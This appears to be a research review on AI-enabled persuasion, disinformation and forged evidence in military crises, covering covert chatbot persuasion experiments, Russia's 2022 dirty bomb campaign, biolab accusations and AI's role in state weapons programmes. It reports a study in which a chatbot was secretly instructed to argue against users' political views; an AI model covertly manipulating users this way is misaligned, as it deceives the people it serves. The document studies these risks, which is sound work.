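In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion in conversations that nobody had arranged. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

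The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary referendum. The covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in a sample of this size. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

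### Why both results can hold

The simplest reason is that many people never received the covert message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and survey experiments practically guarantee that participants receive it. Velez and his co-authors chose basic income because it touches on work, money and AI, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

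Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. After adjustment for this, the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert argument was also much shorter. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one.

Consent also matters, because participants in the open conversation had agreed to take part in a paid study and stayed with the subject, while users of an ordinary chatbot can change the topic or leave. The open conversation changed participants' minds even though they rated their partner as far more likely to be trying to persuade them. The covert group noticed slightly more bias than the control group and was less willing to keep using the chatbot afterwards. A general warning before the conversation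 can also weaken open persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

Over the eight weeks, people whose chatbot favoured basic income had an average of only 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot opposed it had 1.8. Participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings to raise the subject received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is evidence against a strong cumulative effect at low levels of exposure, but it does not rule out an effect when dozens of apparently unconnected accounts repeat a claim every day. Psychologists have long found that repetition makes a statement seem truer, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines whether AI can make campaigns that repeat a message more effective by rewording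 it.

Finally, the two main studies measured opinion differently. The 21 points refer to people who switched sides in an imaginary vote. On the five-point scale that Velez and his co-authors also used, the open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49, or about 12% of the scale's range. That is close to the 13 points out of 100 in the British experiments, so the two studies found broadly similar effects from an open conversation. Both measured those effects within minutes, whereas many people in the covert group had last met the argument days or weeks before. The covert effect was roughly three times as large among people whose chats had offered an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, although this comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to the groups compared.

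A foreign propagandist would rarely get 14 minutes of someone's full attention. War might make that attention easier to get, because frightened people look for news and ask chatbots about it. Neither experiment tested persuasion under these conditions.

### A Russian site before and after AI

DCWeekly, the fake Washington news site in Russia's Storm-1516 operation, offers a rare comparison of a real propaganda campaign before and after it adopted AI. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets. They then started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the copied articles, and sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that described an article's tone as critical of US support for the war in Ukraine. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles from both periods.

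After the site began using AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of its busier pre-AI period, though the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as new staff. To compare quality, they showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site used AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

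AI thus helped the operators publish more without making each article less convincing. But the 880 readers were survey participants who had to read the articles they were given, and the researchers did not measure how many of the site's actual visitors believed anything on it. The site's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine when it carried invented stories like this one.

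The number of people who see propaganda is a poor guide to how many believe it. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 US election, but *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that researchers still disagree about its effect. An international survey led by the Technical University of Munich found that most people did not believe Russia's false claims about its invasion of Ukraine. Becker (2024), summarising the survey for the university, reports that a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories mattered more than regular use of social media in whether people believed the claims.

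Believing a false claim about a war may not change a person's view of the war. In November 2022, researchers showed people in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine corrections of pro-invasion falsehoods. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* reports that the corrections made people less likely to believe the claims but did not change their views of the war. Planting a falsehood might also affect beliefs more than policy views, but the experiment did not test that.

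### Public opinion in a military crisis

No published experiment appears to have shown people a deepfake in a military crisis and then measured their support for retaliation or a nuclear strike. The closest evidence comes from experiments that used written scenarios and no AI.

*Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (Krishnarajan and Tolstrup, 2023) reports a survey of 4,144 Russians conducted a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some read an invented report that Latvia or Georgia was preparing to deploy long-range missiles near the border and had called Russians weak. Others read only that the country had changed the colour of its passports. Support for using military force was 8% in the passport group, 40% among those who read about the missiles, and 48% when the missile report also included a statement by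 President Putin calling the actions a direct threat. A calming statement from him did not significantly reduce support.

These effects are large for one short text, but a forgery would probably achieve less. The survey presented the report as fact, with no denial from the other government and no rival account. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a threat they accept as real, not how many would believe a false report of one. It also tests a government's influence on its own citizens, who are usually easier for it to persuade than foreigners.

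*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) argues that people in Sudan's conflict have rejected truthful material as deepfakes, partly because they judge information by what they already want to believe. Forgers can therefore do damage even if nobody believes their stories, because people who expect deepfakes may also reject a real recording that would have calmed them.

*Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) concludes from a large body of survey research that public support for using nuclear weapons is alarmingly high and easy to change. Lauren Sukin and three co-authors ran an experiment on whether officials respond to that support, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025). British members of parliament and US and British government employees imagined advising their leader after an Iranian chemical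 attack had killed thousands of troops. Some read that 81% of citizens supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

Among the US employees, 57% said they would be likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public supported it, compared with 34% if the public opposed it. The figures for members of parliament were 35% and 19%, but only 103 took part and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Public opinion had a weaker effect in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Because these officials were reacting to a poll they had read about, a convincing false impression of public anger might influence advisers even if the propaganda had changed few people's minds. However, nobody in the experiment doubted or checked the poll.

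### Persuading a public and deceiving officials

An influence campaign that aims to weaken a country's support for an ally has to change many people's minds, and the change has to last until it affects a vote or a policy. A shift of a few percentage points can matter if the public is evenly divided. Someone who wants to provoke a military response may need to deceive only a handful of officials, and only until they give an order, so the deception could work even if its effect faded within months and most people never saw the message.

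In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a short panic and a momentary fall in US stock futures before officials denied the story, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). The denial came quickly, but traders who had already sold could not undo their sales. A missile launch would be much harder to reverse, though a commander would also have far more reason to check first.

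Suppose a forgery has a 5% chance of convincing any one official. If ten officials see it and judge it independently, the chance that at least one believes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If three particular officials must all believe it before anyone can act, and they also judge independently, the chance is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. In practice their judgements are not independent, since the second official may trust the forgery because the first passed it on. The risk then depends much more on how officials check one another's information than on how persuasive the forgery is to an average reader.

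## False claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Governments were making false accusations about these weapons long before AI could help. In the most dangerous recent case, Russia told Western governments in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to detonate a dirty bomb. Those governments rejected the claim the same day, but some American officials feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon. A false claim can therefore worsen a crisis even when nobody believes it, because opponents will wonder why the accuser is making it.

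### What the accusations are for

A government that wants to attack can use an alleged weapon as a pretext. Around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian media accused Ukraine of seeking nuclear weapons, and then increasingly of building dirty bombs. Goldenberg and Potter (2022) collected these stories in *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions*. The nuclear claim was easy to disprove, and they suspect that some Russian media deliberately conflated it with the dirty bomb claim. One article, published the day after the invasion began, said the invasion had already stopped the dirty bomb work, which provided an excuse for why nobody had found a bomb.

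Accusations can also intimidate an opponent's allies. Clark (2022), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, judged that Russia's defence minister made the dirty bomb accusation in calls to NATO governments to frighten them and press Ukraine into concessions.

A state that plans to use a weapon can blame the victim in advance. Trevithick (2022), in *Russian Media Floats Batshit Fake Iskander Missile Dirty Bomb Claim*, recalls that Russian officials accused Syrian rebels and foreign governments of planning chemical attacks, as cover for attacks by the Syrian government. But he adds that such attacks did not always follow, so an accusation is a reason for alarm but does not reliably predict an attack. After a real attack, the state can repeat the accusation to deny responsibility.

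The accuser may also be sincere. Leaders can receive bad intelligence, or hear what their officials think they want to hear, and then warn the world about a plot that does not exist.

### Why they are hard to refute

A video of people choking in a gas attack cannot show which chemical they inhaled. A laboratory needs samples to identify it, but the attackers may control the site. If so, they can keep inspectors out while rain, sunlight or a cleaning crew removes the traces.

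Accusations about a planned attack are even harder to disprove, because there may be no site to examine. Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, told reporters that a dirty bomb was just a shell with radioactive waste in it and that work on one was very difficult to detect, according to AFP's *UN Security Council discusses Russia 'dirty bomb' claim* (2022). By that reasoning, an inspection that found nothing would not have cleared Ukraine. Radio Sputnik, a Russian state broadcaster, had already suggested that the natural-looking background radiation around Chernobyl was hiding the work.

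Many false claims also start from something real. Ukraine does have nuclear research institutes and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, so an accuser can name an actual building and leave Ukraine to prove that no weapons work is happening there.

### Russia's dirty bomb claim, day by day

The claim that Ukraine was preparing a radiological device was more than eight months old by October 2022. Goldenberg and Potter trace it to a Telegram post of 4 February, with screenshots that supposedly showed Ukrainian troops preparing the device. A Ukrainian news agency replied that the text contained mistakes a native speaker would be unlikely to make, and that the device looked like an ordinary homemade bomb with a radiation meter on top. On 6 March, three Russian news agencies ran nearly identical stories citing the same unnamed official source. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) describes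 how, in May, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel misrepresented remarks by Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as support for the claim.

Most of these early stories were for Russian audiences. In October, Russia's most senior officials began making the claim abroad. Ukrainian forces were then threatening to trap about 25,000 Russian troops near Kherson, on the west bank of the Dnipro river. *Six Days in October*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs what happened next.

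On 21 October, two days before the accusation, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, for the first time since May. According to CBS News's description of a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, Austin told Shoigu that Washington knew what Russia was contemplating. He also warned that if Russia used nuclear weapons, the United States would reconsider the limits it had placed on its role in Ukraine.

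On Sunday 23 October, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that Ukraine was preparing a provocation with a dirty bomb. Antelava, in *Russia’s disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic*, thought the release looked highly coordinated. Later that day, Shoigu called the American, British, French and Turkish defence ministers, acting on President Putin's direct orders according to *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022). The United States, Britain and France called the claim "transparently false" in a joint statement and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation.

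On Monday 24 October, Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, repeated the allegation to his American and British counterparts. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that two Ukrainian organisations had orders to build a dirty bomb and that the work was in its "final stage", according to AFP's *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). He said his forces were preparing to operate on contaminated ground. Russia also sent the UN secretary-general a letter about "nuclear terrorism". Ukraine invited international inspectors into the country.

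The Foreign Ministry published photographs the same day. The main one showed clear plastic bags with a radiation symbol and the label "RADIOAKTIVNO", which is Slovenian. The Ukrainian word in Latin letters would be "radioaktyvno". Slovenia's radioactive waste agency had taken the photograph in 2010 for presentations, and the bags contained smoke detectors, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is stored safely* (2022). A second photograph, supposedly of a control room in Kharkiv, showed one at a reactor near St Petersburg. DW's *Fact check* (2022) found it on the website of Russia's nuclear corporation. A third showed the Beloyarsk nuclear plant, also in Russia.

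The ministry said Ukraine would disguise the explosion of a dirty bomb as that of a small Russian nuclear warhead. This made little technical sense, since a dirty bomb causes no nuclear blast.

On Tuesday 25 October, the UN Security Council discussed the claim behind closed doors. Britain's representative, James Kariuki, said afterwards that Russia had presented no new evidence. The same day, Slovenia publicly identified its photograph, and President Biden said that using a tactical nuclear weapon would be an "incredibly serious mistake", but that he did not know whether Russia was planning a false flag attack.

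On Wednesday 26 October, Putin made the accusation himself. He also oversaw Russia's annual nuclear exercise that day, which included launches of long-range missiles. Shoigu called the Indian and Chinese defence ministers. India's minister, Rajnath Singh, replied that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. Sputnik, citing one unnamed source, made a more elaborate claim that Ukraine had built a dummy Russian missile and planned to fill it with radioactive material and shoot it down over Chernobyl. Trevithick notes that some of Russia's supporting slides looked as if they had been made for an earlier accusation about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

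On Thursday 27 October, Putin repeated the claim at a conference but said that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine would make no political or military sense for Russia. Polyansky gave the last urgent warning on Friday 28 October, and the coordinated campaign then stopped.

IAEA inspectors began work three days later, on 31 October. They visited a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a mining and processing plant in Zhovti Vody and a rocket factory in Dnipro. On 3 November the IAEA (2022) reported that its inspectors had unfettered access and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. The result remained provisional on 16 November, when TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Grossi as saying that the agency was still checking environmental samples. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) reports that on 17 November the IAEA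 adopted a resolution welcoming the finding.

The inspection did not change Russia's story. Its ambassador in Washington repeated the allegation on 8 November, five days after the IAEA's announcement, according to *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022).

### How Washington read the danger

American officials did not believe Russia's claim that Ukraine had a dirty bomb, but they worried about why Russia had made it. They were especially worried because Western agencies had learned of Russian officials discussing a nuclear strike, Sciutto reports in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*. The agencies never saw Russia preparing its nuclear forces, but one American official said they might have missed the movement of a single small weapon.

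Accounts of the intelligence differ. Bugos, citing CNN and The New York Times, reports that Putin had not joined the discussions and that US officials disagreed about whether these showed any intention to act. Woodward's account, as AP summarises it, is more alarming. It refers to credible conversations "inside the Kremlin" that Putin was seriously considering using nuclear weapons, and puts the chance of nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson.

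That estimate depended on a defeat that never happened, since Russia pulled its troops out of the city in November before Ukraine could surround them. It also concerned what Putin might do if his army collapsed, and does not establish that the dirty bomb story was a pretext. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, compared the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and concluded that, without verifiable evidence, all of them could explain Russia's restraint to some degree.

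CSIS considers five explanations for the claims: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, a genuine fear, a message to the Russian public, and a distraction. It thinks preparation and genuine fear both fit much of the evidence, and that a veiled threat is a weaker explanation because Russia made no clear demand and moved no nuclear forces. The lack of movement is also evidence against preparation, but weaker evidence if Russia could have moved a small weapon unseen. Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin unlikely to be preparing imminent false-flag dirty bomb attack* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, which published Clark's assessment, considered an imminent false flag attack or nuclear strike unlikely at the time.

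The right response depended on which explanation was correct. Putting bombers on alert might have discouraged a bluff, but it could also have convinced a frightened Russian leadership that an attack was coming. The United States relied almost entirely on public statements and private diplomacy, and asked India and China to speak out against nuclear use. American officials later said this probably helped, though one told Sciutto that he could not prove it.

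A dirty bomb would have had much smaller physical effects than the crisis might suggest. Pavel Podvig, a UN disarmament researcher, told Schifrin that such a bomb might affect an area only a few hundred feet across. A NATO official said the alliance would probably respond less forcefully to a dirty bomb than to a nuclear weapon. Each side's conclusions about the other's next move mattered more than any contamination would have.

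Russia made a similar accusation on 24 February 2026, when its foreign intelligence service said that France and Britain were considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman added that the plans included at least a dirty bomb. Liang (2026) notes in *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* that, unlike in 2022, Russia had not recently suffered major defeats and its most senior officials did not take up the claim. The evidence was poor both times, so the rank of the people repeating such a claim is probably a better guide for foreign governments than the quality of the evidence.

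### Were deepfakes involved?

In *Introduction*, an editor's essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Drollette (2026) writes that Putin used deepfakes to promote the dirty bomb story. He attributes this argument to the researcher Polina Sinovets, who wrote about the crisis for the same issue. A newsletter summary of her article (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a disinformation campaign and a real danger of nuclear war, but does not mention deepfakes.

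The available evidence does not support the claim about deepfakes. The Foreign Ministry's pictures were genuine but had false captions. Fact-checkers traced the pictures to real places, and Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, credits two open-source investigators with identifying several of them. The rest of the campaign consisted of telephone calls, speeches, a letter, and news stories from unnamed sources.

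Early in the invasion, Kremlin supporters circulated a deepfake video of President Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to surrender, and by mid-October 2022 DFRLab was describing deepfakes that worked live on video calls. Investigators may have missed a deepfake about a dirty bomb. But ministers and generals did not need one, because governments pay attention when a nuclear power's defence minister calls, whatever evidence he has.

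### AIDS, biological laboratories and chemical attacks

The Soviet Union's best-known accusation of this kind began in July 1983, when an Indian newspaper with links to the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, published an anonymous letter. The writer, supposedly an American scientist, claimed that the United States had created AIDS as a biological weapon at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland. A Soviet weekly revived the story in 1985 and cited the Indian newspaper as its source. Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, then supported the story with an incorrect scientific argument.

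By 1987, after four years, the story had appeared in more than 80 countries and about 30 languages. The campaign had relied on a forged letter, a chain of newspapers and a real scientist. Soviet officials backed away from the story that year under American pressure, when Moscow also wanted American help with AIDS research. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the KGB's role.

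On 6 March 2022, the day its news agencies ran matching stories about a dirty bomb, Russia also accused Ukraine of developing biological weapons. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) recounts that Russia said it had found documents confirming a US-funded weapons programme. Ukraine did have US-funded laboratories, but Lederer (2022), reporting for AP, explains that Ukraine owns and runs them and that the money comes from a programme to prevent deadly outbreaks. That programme grew out of work in the 1990s to dismantle Soviet weapons.

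Russia pursued the accusation through every stage of the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint process. A special meeting of the convention's members in September 2022 ended without agreement. Russia formally complained to the Security Council on 24 October, the day of Kirillov's dirty bomb briefing. It later proposed an investigation by all 15 council members, which would have been the first of its kind.

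Only China voted with Russia. Three countries voted against and ten abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). Among those that abstained, Ireland said Russia had offered no credible evidence, and Albania called its claims disinformation and fantasies. Brazil and India, which also abstained, called for a binding system of inspections, which the convention lacks. Ukraine therefore had no standing inspectorate to invite, whereas it had been able to invite the IAEA.

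The story resurfaced in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Sputnik's *Ukraine’s Biolabs* (2026) presented this as confirmation that Russia had been right. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, and Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) both rejected that reading. Funding a laboratory that studies dangerous germs is not evidence of a weapons programme, and AP had reported the funding in 2022. A senior American official gave the accusation more credibility than fake accounts could have. AI may have helped to translate or repeat it since then, but the accusation did not depend on AI.

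Russia disputed real chemical attacks in Syria. After sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013, Russia and the Syrian government blamed the rebels. Russia said that Britain had helped stage the April 2018 attack in Douma, and brought Syrian witnesses to The Hague to say that a widely shared hospital video was misleading.

Two former inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) challenged its findings on Douma. One had written an engineering assessment, later leaked, which suggested that someone had placed the gas cylinders by hand. The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence. Its investigators later tested the theory that someone had staged the attack, found no support for it, and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. These disputes began before AI could generate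 convincing video, and were about how to interpret real footage and the accounts of real witnesses.

### Nuclear rumours in India, Pakistan and Iran

On 10 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, India struck a Pakistani air base near the Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. Social media users claimed that the strikes had hit the storage site and caused a radiation leak, and pointed to satellite images and flight-tracking data as proof. An Indian air marshal denied that India had struck the hills, and the IAEA said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation.

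Although Wan mentions AI-generated content from this conflict, AI may not have produced the radiation rumour. People could have started it by speculating about a real strike near a secretive site. The rumour could still have caused harm, because a Pakistani officer who believed it might have concluded that India was attacking Pakistan's nuclear forces.

The evidence of AI use is clearer in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, but the connection with nuclear weapons is weaker. Iranian operators used Anthropic's model to write as a Revolutionary Guard spokesman, but this does not show that AI created a false nuclear alarm. Iran's nuclear programme attracts such rumours even without AI. In October 2024 and June 2025, social media users mistook earthquakes in Semnan province for secret nuclear tests. Seismologists can usually distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests by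 the shape of the seismic waves.

### What AI adds

AI could remove several of the mistakes that exposed the Russian forgeries of 2022. A language model would correct the Ukrainian grammar in the February screenshots, and an image generator could produce a picture of bags with a Ukrainian label. Fact-checkers identified the October photographs by searching the internet for earlier copies, but a newly generated picture has no earlier copies. Fact-checkers would have to look for errors in the picture or compare it with the real building.

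Forged documents are probably the more serious problem for governments. A false laboratory report or military order only has to look right to a few readers, and a model can copy the layout, vocabulary and tone of real ones. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic has already used AI to forge government papers. The forger still has to explain where the document came from, and the intelligence service that receives it can check the names, dates and reference numbers against other documents it has.

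Fake satellite images are harder for the public to judge because few people know what a missile base looks like from above. A forger could add launchers to a real image or erase them. Another satellite can photograph the same place to check the image, but clouds and orbits may delay it for hours or days, and the launchers could have moved by then.

AI also makes it easier to spread one accusation in many languages. The AIDS story took four years, with the help of translators and friendly newspapers, to appear in about 30 languages. The French advertising agency that Anthropic investigated published in about 20 languages from a single account. Few people read most of those articles, so publishing with less labour does not guarantee a comparable effect. Drollette, drawing on hypothetical scenarios in an essay by the security scholar Herbert Lin, also worries that analysts may not be able to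 check hundreds of fakes in time.

A state that spreads a story covertly can also plausibly deny being behind it. Sophie Williams-Dunning, in RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026), notes that campaigns of AI videos give Russia a plausible deniability that its official broadcasters never had. Russia gave up that deniability in October 2022, when its own ministers made the accusation.

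### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty party gains when it can dismiss real evidence as fake. Such denials become more believable as people learn how good forgeries are, even if the liar never forges anything.

Suppose an air force drops chlorine on a town and residents film the victims. In 2018, a government that wanted to deny the attack had to allege a plot involving actors, directors and a film crew, all of whom would have had to stay silent. Today it can say that one person generated the videos on a laptop. It can also flood social media with crude fakes of the same attack, so that when journalists expose them, the genuine recordings look suspect too. Software for detecting AI images does not solve the problem, because it sometimes labels real photographs as fake, and the government can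 cite the result.

The attacker may only need to create enough doubt to delay sanctions or give a friendly government an excuse for doing nothing, which does not require convincing most people.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could keep support by calling true stories about their scandals misinformation. In experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, using scandals involving real politicians, the tactic helped when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, so viewers may be readier to doubt a recording now. None of the scandals involved a war or a chemical attack, but people in Sudan have already rejected truthful material as deepfakes during wartime.

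### How investigators check an alleged attack

International investigators can best counter both forged attacks and false denials because they do not have to rely on images. Which body investigates depends on the type of weapon.

| Body | Who can start an investigation | What it can establish | Speed in a known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | A member state, or the head of the organisation | Whether someone used a chemical weapon and, in Syria, who did | Douma, 2018: 14 days to reach the site, almost 11 months to the final report |
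| IAEA | The agency, under its agreements with states, or a state that invites it | Whether a site has undeclared nuclear material or activities | Ukraine, 2022: 8 days to begin, 11 days to a first finding |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Any UN member state | Whether someone used a chemical, biological or toxin weapon, but usually not who | Ghouta, 2013: 5 days to reach the area, 26 days to a report |

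The OPCW has its own inspectors and a network of approved laboratories. The UN mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, has no standing team, so the secretary-general has to assemble one from a list of experts that governments have nominated. A UN team reached Ghouta quickly because it was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, but it still needed a ceasefire to enter the area.

The IAEA mainly checks nuclear materials such as uranium and plutonium, but a dirty bomb could contain radioactive material from other sources. A clean result at three Ukrainian sites could therefore refute Russia's claims about those sites but could not rule out a bomb elsewhere. It was still strong evidence against the accusation, because Russia had chosen which sites to name.

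Physical samples are the hardest evidence to fake. A forger would have to make the right chemical, place it in a pattern that fits the wind and the damage, and produce matching injuries in people whom doctors can examine. Inspectors collect soil, weapon fragments, and blood or urine from victims, in which traces of some nerve agents remain for weeks. They seal each sample, record everyone who handles it (the chain of custody), and send portions to at least two laboratories, along with control samples that test the laboratories' accuracy. Impurities in a sample can also help identify who made the chemical. After the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, investigators used impurities to link the sarin to the Syrian government's stockpile.

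The chain of custody is weaker when inspectors cannot collect samples themselves. Inspectors never reached Khan Shaykhun because the journey was too dangerous, and they relied partly on samples that other people had collected. Russia attacked the findings on those grounds. To address this weakness, investigators compare samples with interviews, medical records, flight data, and original photo and video files. Original files contain more information about when and where they were recorded than copies on social media do. A false video may pass one of these checks but is much less likely to pass them all.

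Naming the attacker requires more evidence, and governments can block the attempt. In October 2017, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate the next month, and the OPCW's members had to create a new team in 2018.

These methods are too slow for a fast-moving crisis. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack and a week before inspectors reached the site. They relied on their own intelligence, which the public could not examine. Later findings supported their view that a chemical attack had taken place, but came too late to prevent the strikes if that view had been wrong.

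During the dirty bomb crisis, the quickest refutations came from the three governments that issued a statement on the first day and from the Slovenian officials and open-source investigators who had identified the photographs by the third day. Ukraine's invitation to the IAEA also supported its denial before the inspectors arrived, because inviting them would have been a large risk if Ukraine were hiding a bomb. An accused government can offer that kind of reassurance only when it controls the site and wants it examined. The Syrian government and its Russian allies controlled the area around Douma, and inspectors had to wait for access.

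## What AI adds to states' weapons programmes

AI makes it easier to fabricate an accusation about a secret weapon, and it may also help a state build one. Public evidence suggests that AI speeds up research and planning for people who already have the relevant skills, but helps much less with the slow physical work of producing a weapon. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has used AI in a secret chemical or biological weapons programme.

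### Novices, experts and intentions

Much of the debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction concerns novices, such as a terrorist with a chatbot and no laboratory experience. Specialists call help for such people "uplift", and call an improvement in what experts can do "raising the ceiling". For a state with trained scientists, laboratories and money, AI would mostly raise the ceiling. Its chemists already know the chemistry, but they might use a chatbot to search decades of literature in an afternoon. States that are poorer, or new to a type of weapon, fall somewhere between novices and experts.

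The capability AI adds matters only if a government wants to use it. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, criticise much of the literature for neglecting intent. A government would ask whether AI improves on a method that already works, and whether a conventional weapon could do the same job more easily. Weapons scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago, which leaves AI less to improve. Bureaucracy may hinder even a willing government, because AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same team.

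### Five stages of a weapons programme

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, paid for Bajema and Zarka's year-long study. They interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions, and held a workshop where experts developed scenarios for the next five to ten years. Most respondents came from the United States and its allies, and they could skip questions outside their field.

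The study divides a weapons programme into research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. AI helps a great deal with research, where scientists can run simulations and compare many possibilities on a computer, although a promising result may still fail in a real experiment. During acquisition, it can speed up purchasing and make a cover story more convincing, but it cannot replace materials that governments control. In production, it can help staff run an existing plant more efficiently.

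Weaponisation means turning the material into a usable weapon. Bajema and Zarka see major obstacles to using AI at this stage for biological weapons, partly because the work has few civilian uses and so has left little data for a model to learn from. AI becomes more useful again at the delivery stage, for planning and targeting.

A programme has to complete all five stages, which limits the value of speeding up one of them. Suppose research takes two years and the other stages together take eight. If AI halves the research time, the programme takes nine years instead of ten.

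The table gives the study's verdict on each type of weapon, with the number of people who answered most of the core survey questions.

| Weapon | Respondents per question | Where AI helps | Main remaining barrier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20–42 | Simulation, manufacturing, maintenance, targeting | Obtaining and processing nuclear material | More efficient, but not more accessible |
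| Biological | 29–53 | Mostly early research | Unpredictable organisms and the need for hands-on skill | New efficiencies, old obstacles |
| Chemical | 17–34 | Research and more efficient production | Safe handling and production at scale | Gradual gains |

AI might make more difference to a country starting a nuclear weapons programme than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their weapons. However, although the basic science is public, the important design details are secret, so a newcomer would lack the data needed for a specialised model. States that have such data risk having it stolen by an adversary when they digitise it for AI.

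The study is less clear about who gains most from AI in biological and chemical weapons. Its main text names states with strong technical expertise, but its appendix names people with mid-level expertise, such as trained scientists who have never worked on weapons. A state starting a new programme could fit both descriptions, since it may have money and good scientists but no weapons specialists.

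For all three types of weapon, respondents saw disinformation and help with planning an operation as the most immediate risks. They overwhelmingly agreed that AI-generated falsehoods could disrupt the public health response to a biological attack and increase casualties. Bajema and Zarka suggest that a false flag chemical attack could have more impact than a real one. They see interest shifting from mass casualties towards assassination, sabotage and other small attacks. These are easier for a state to deny and leave more room for competing stories about who was responsible.

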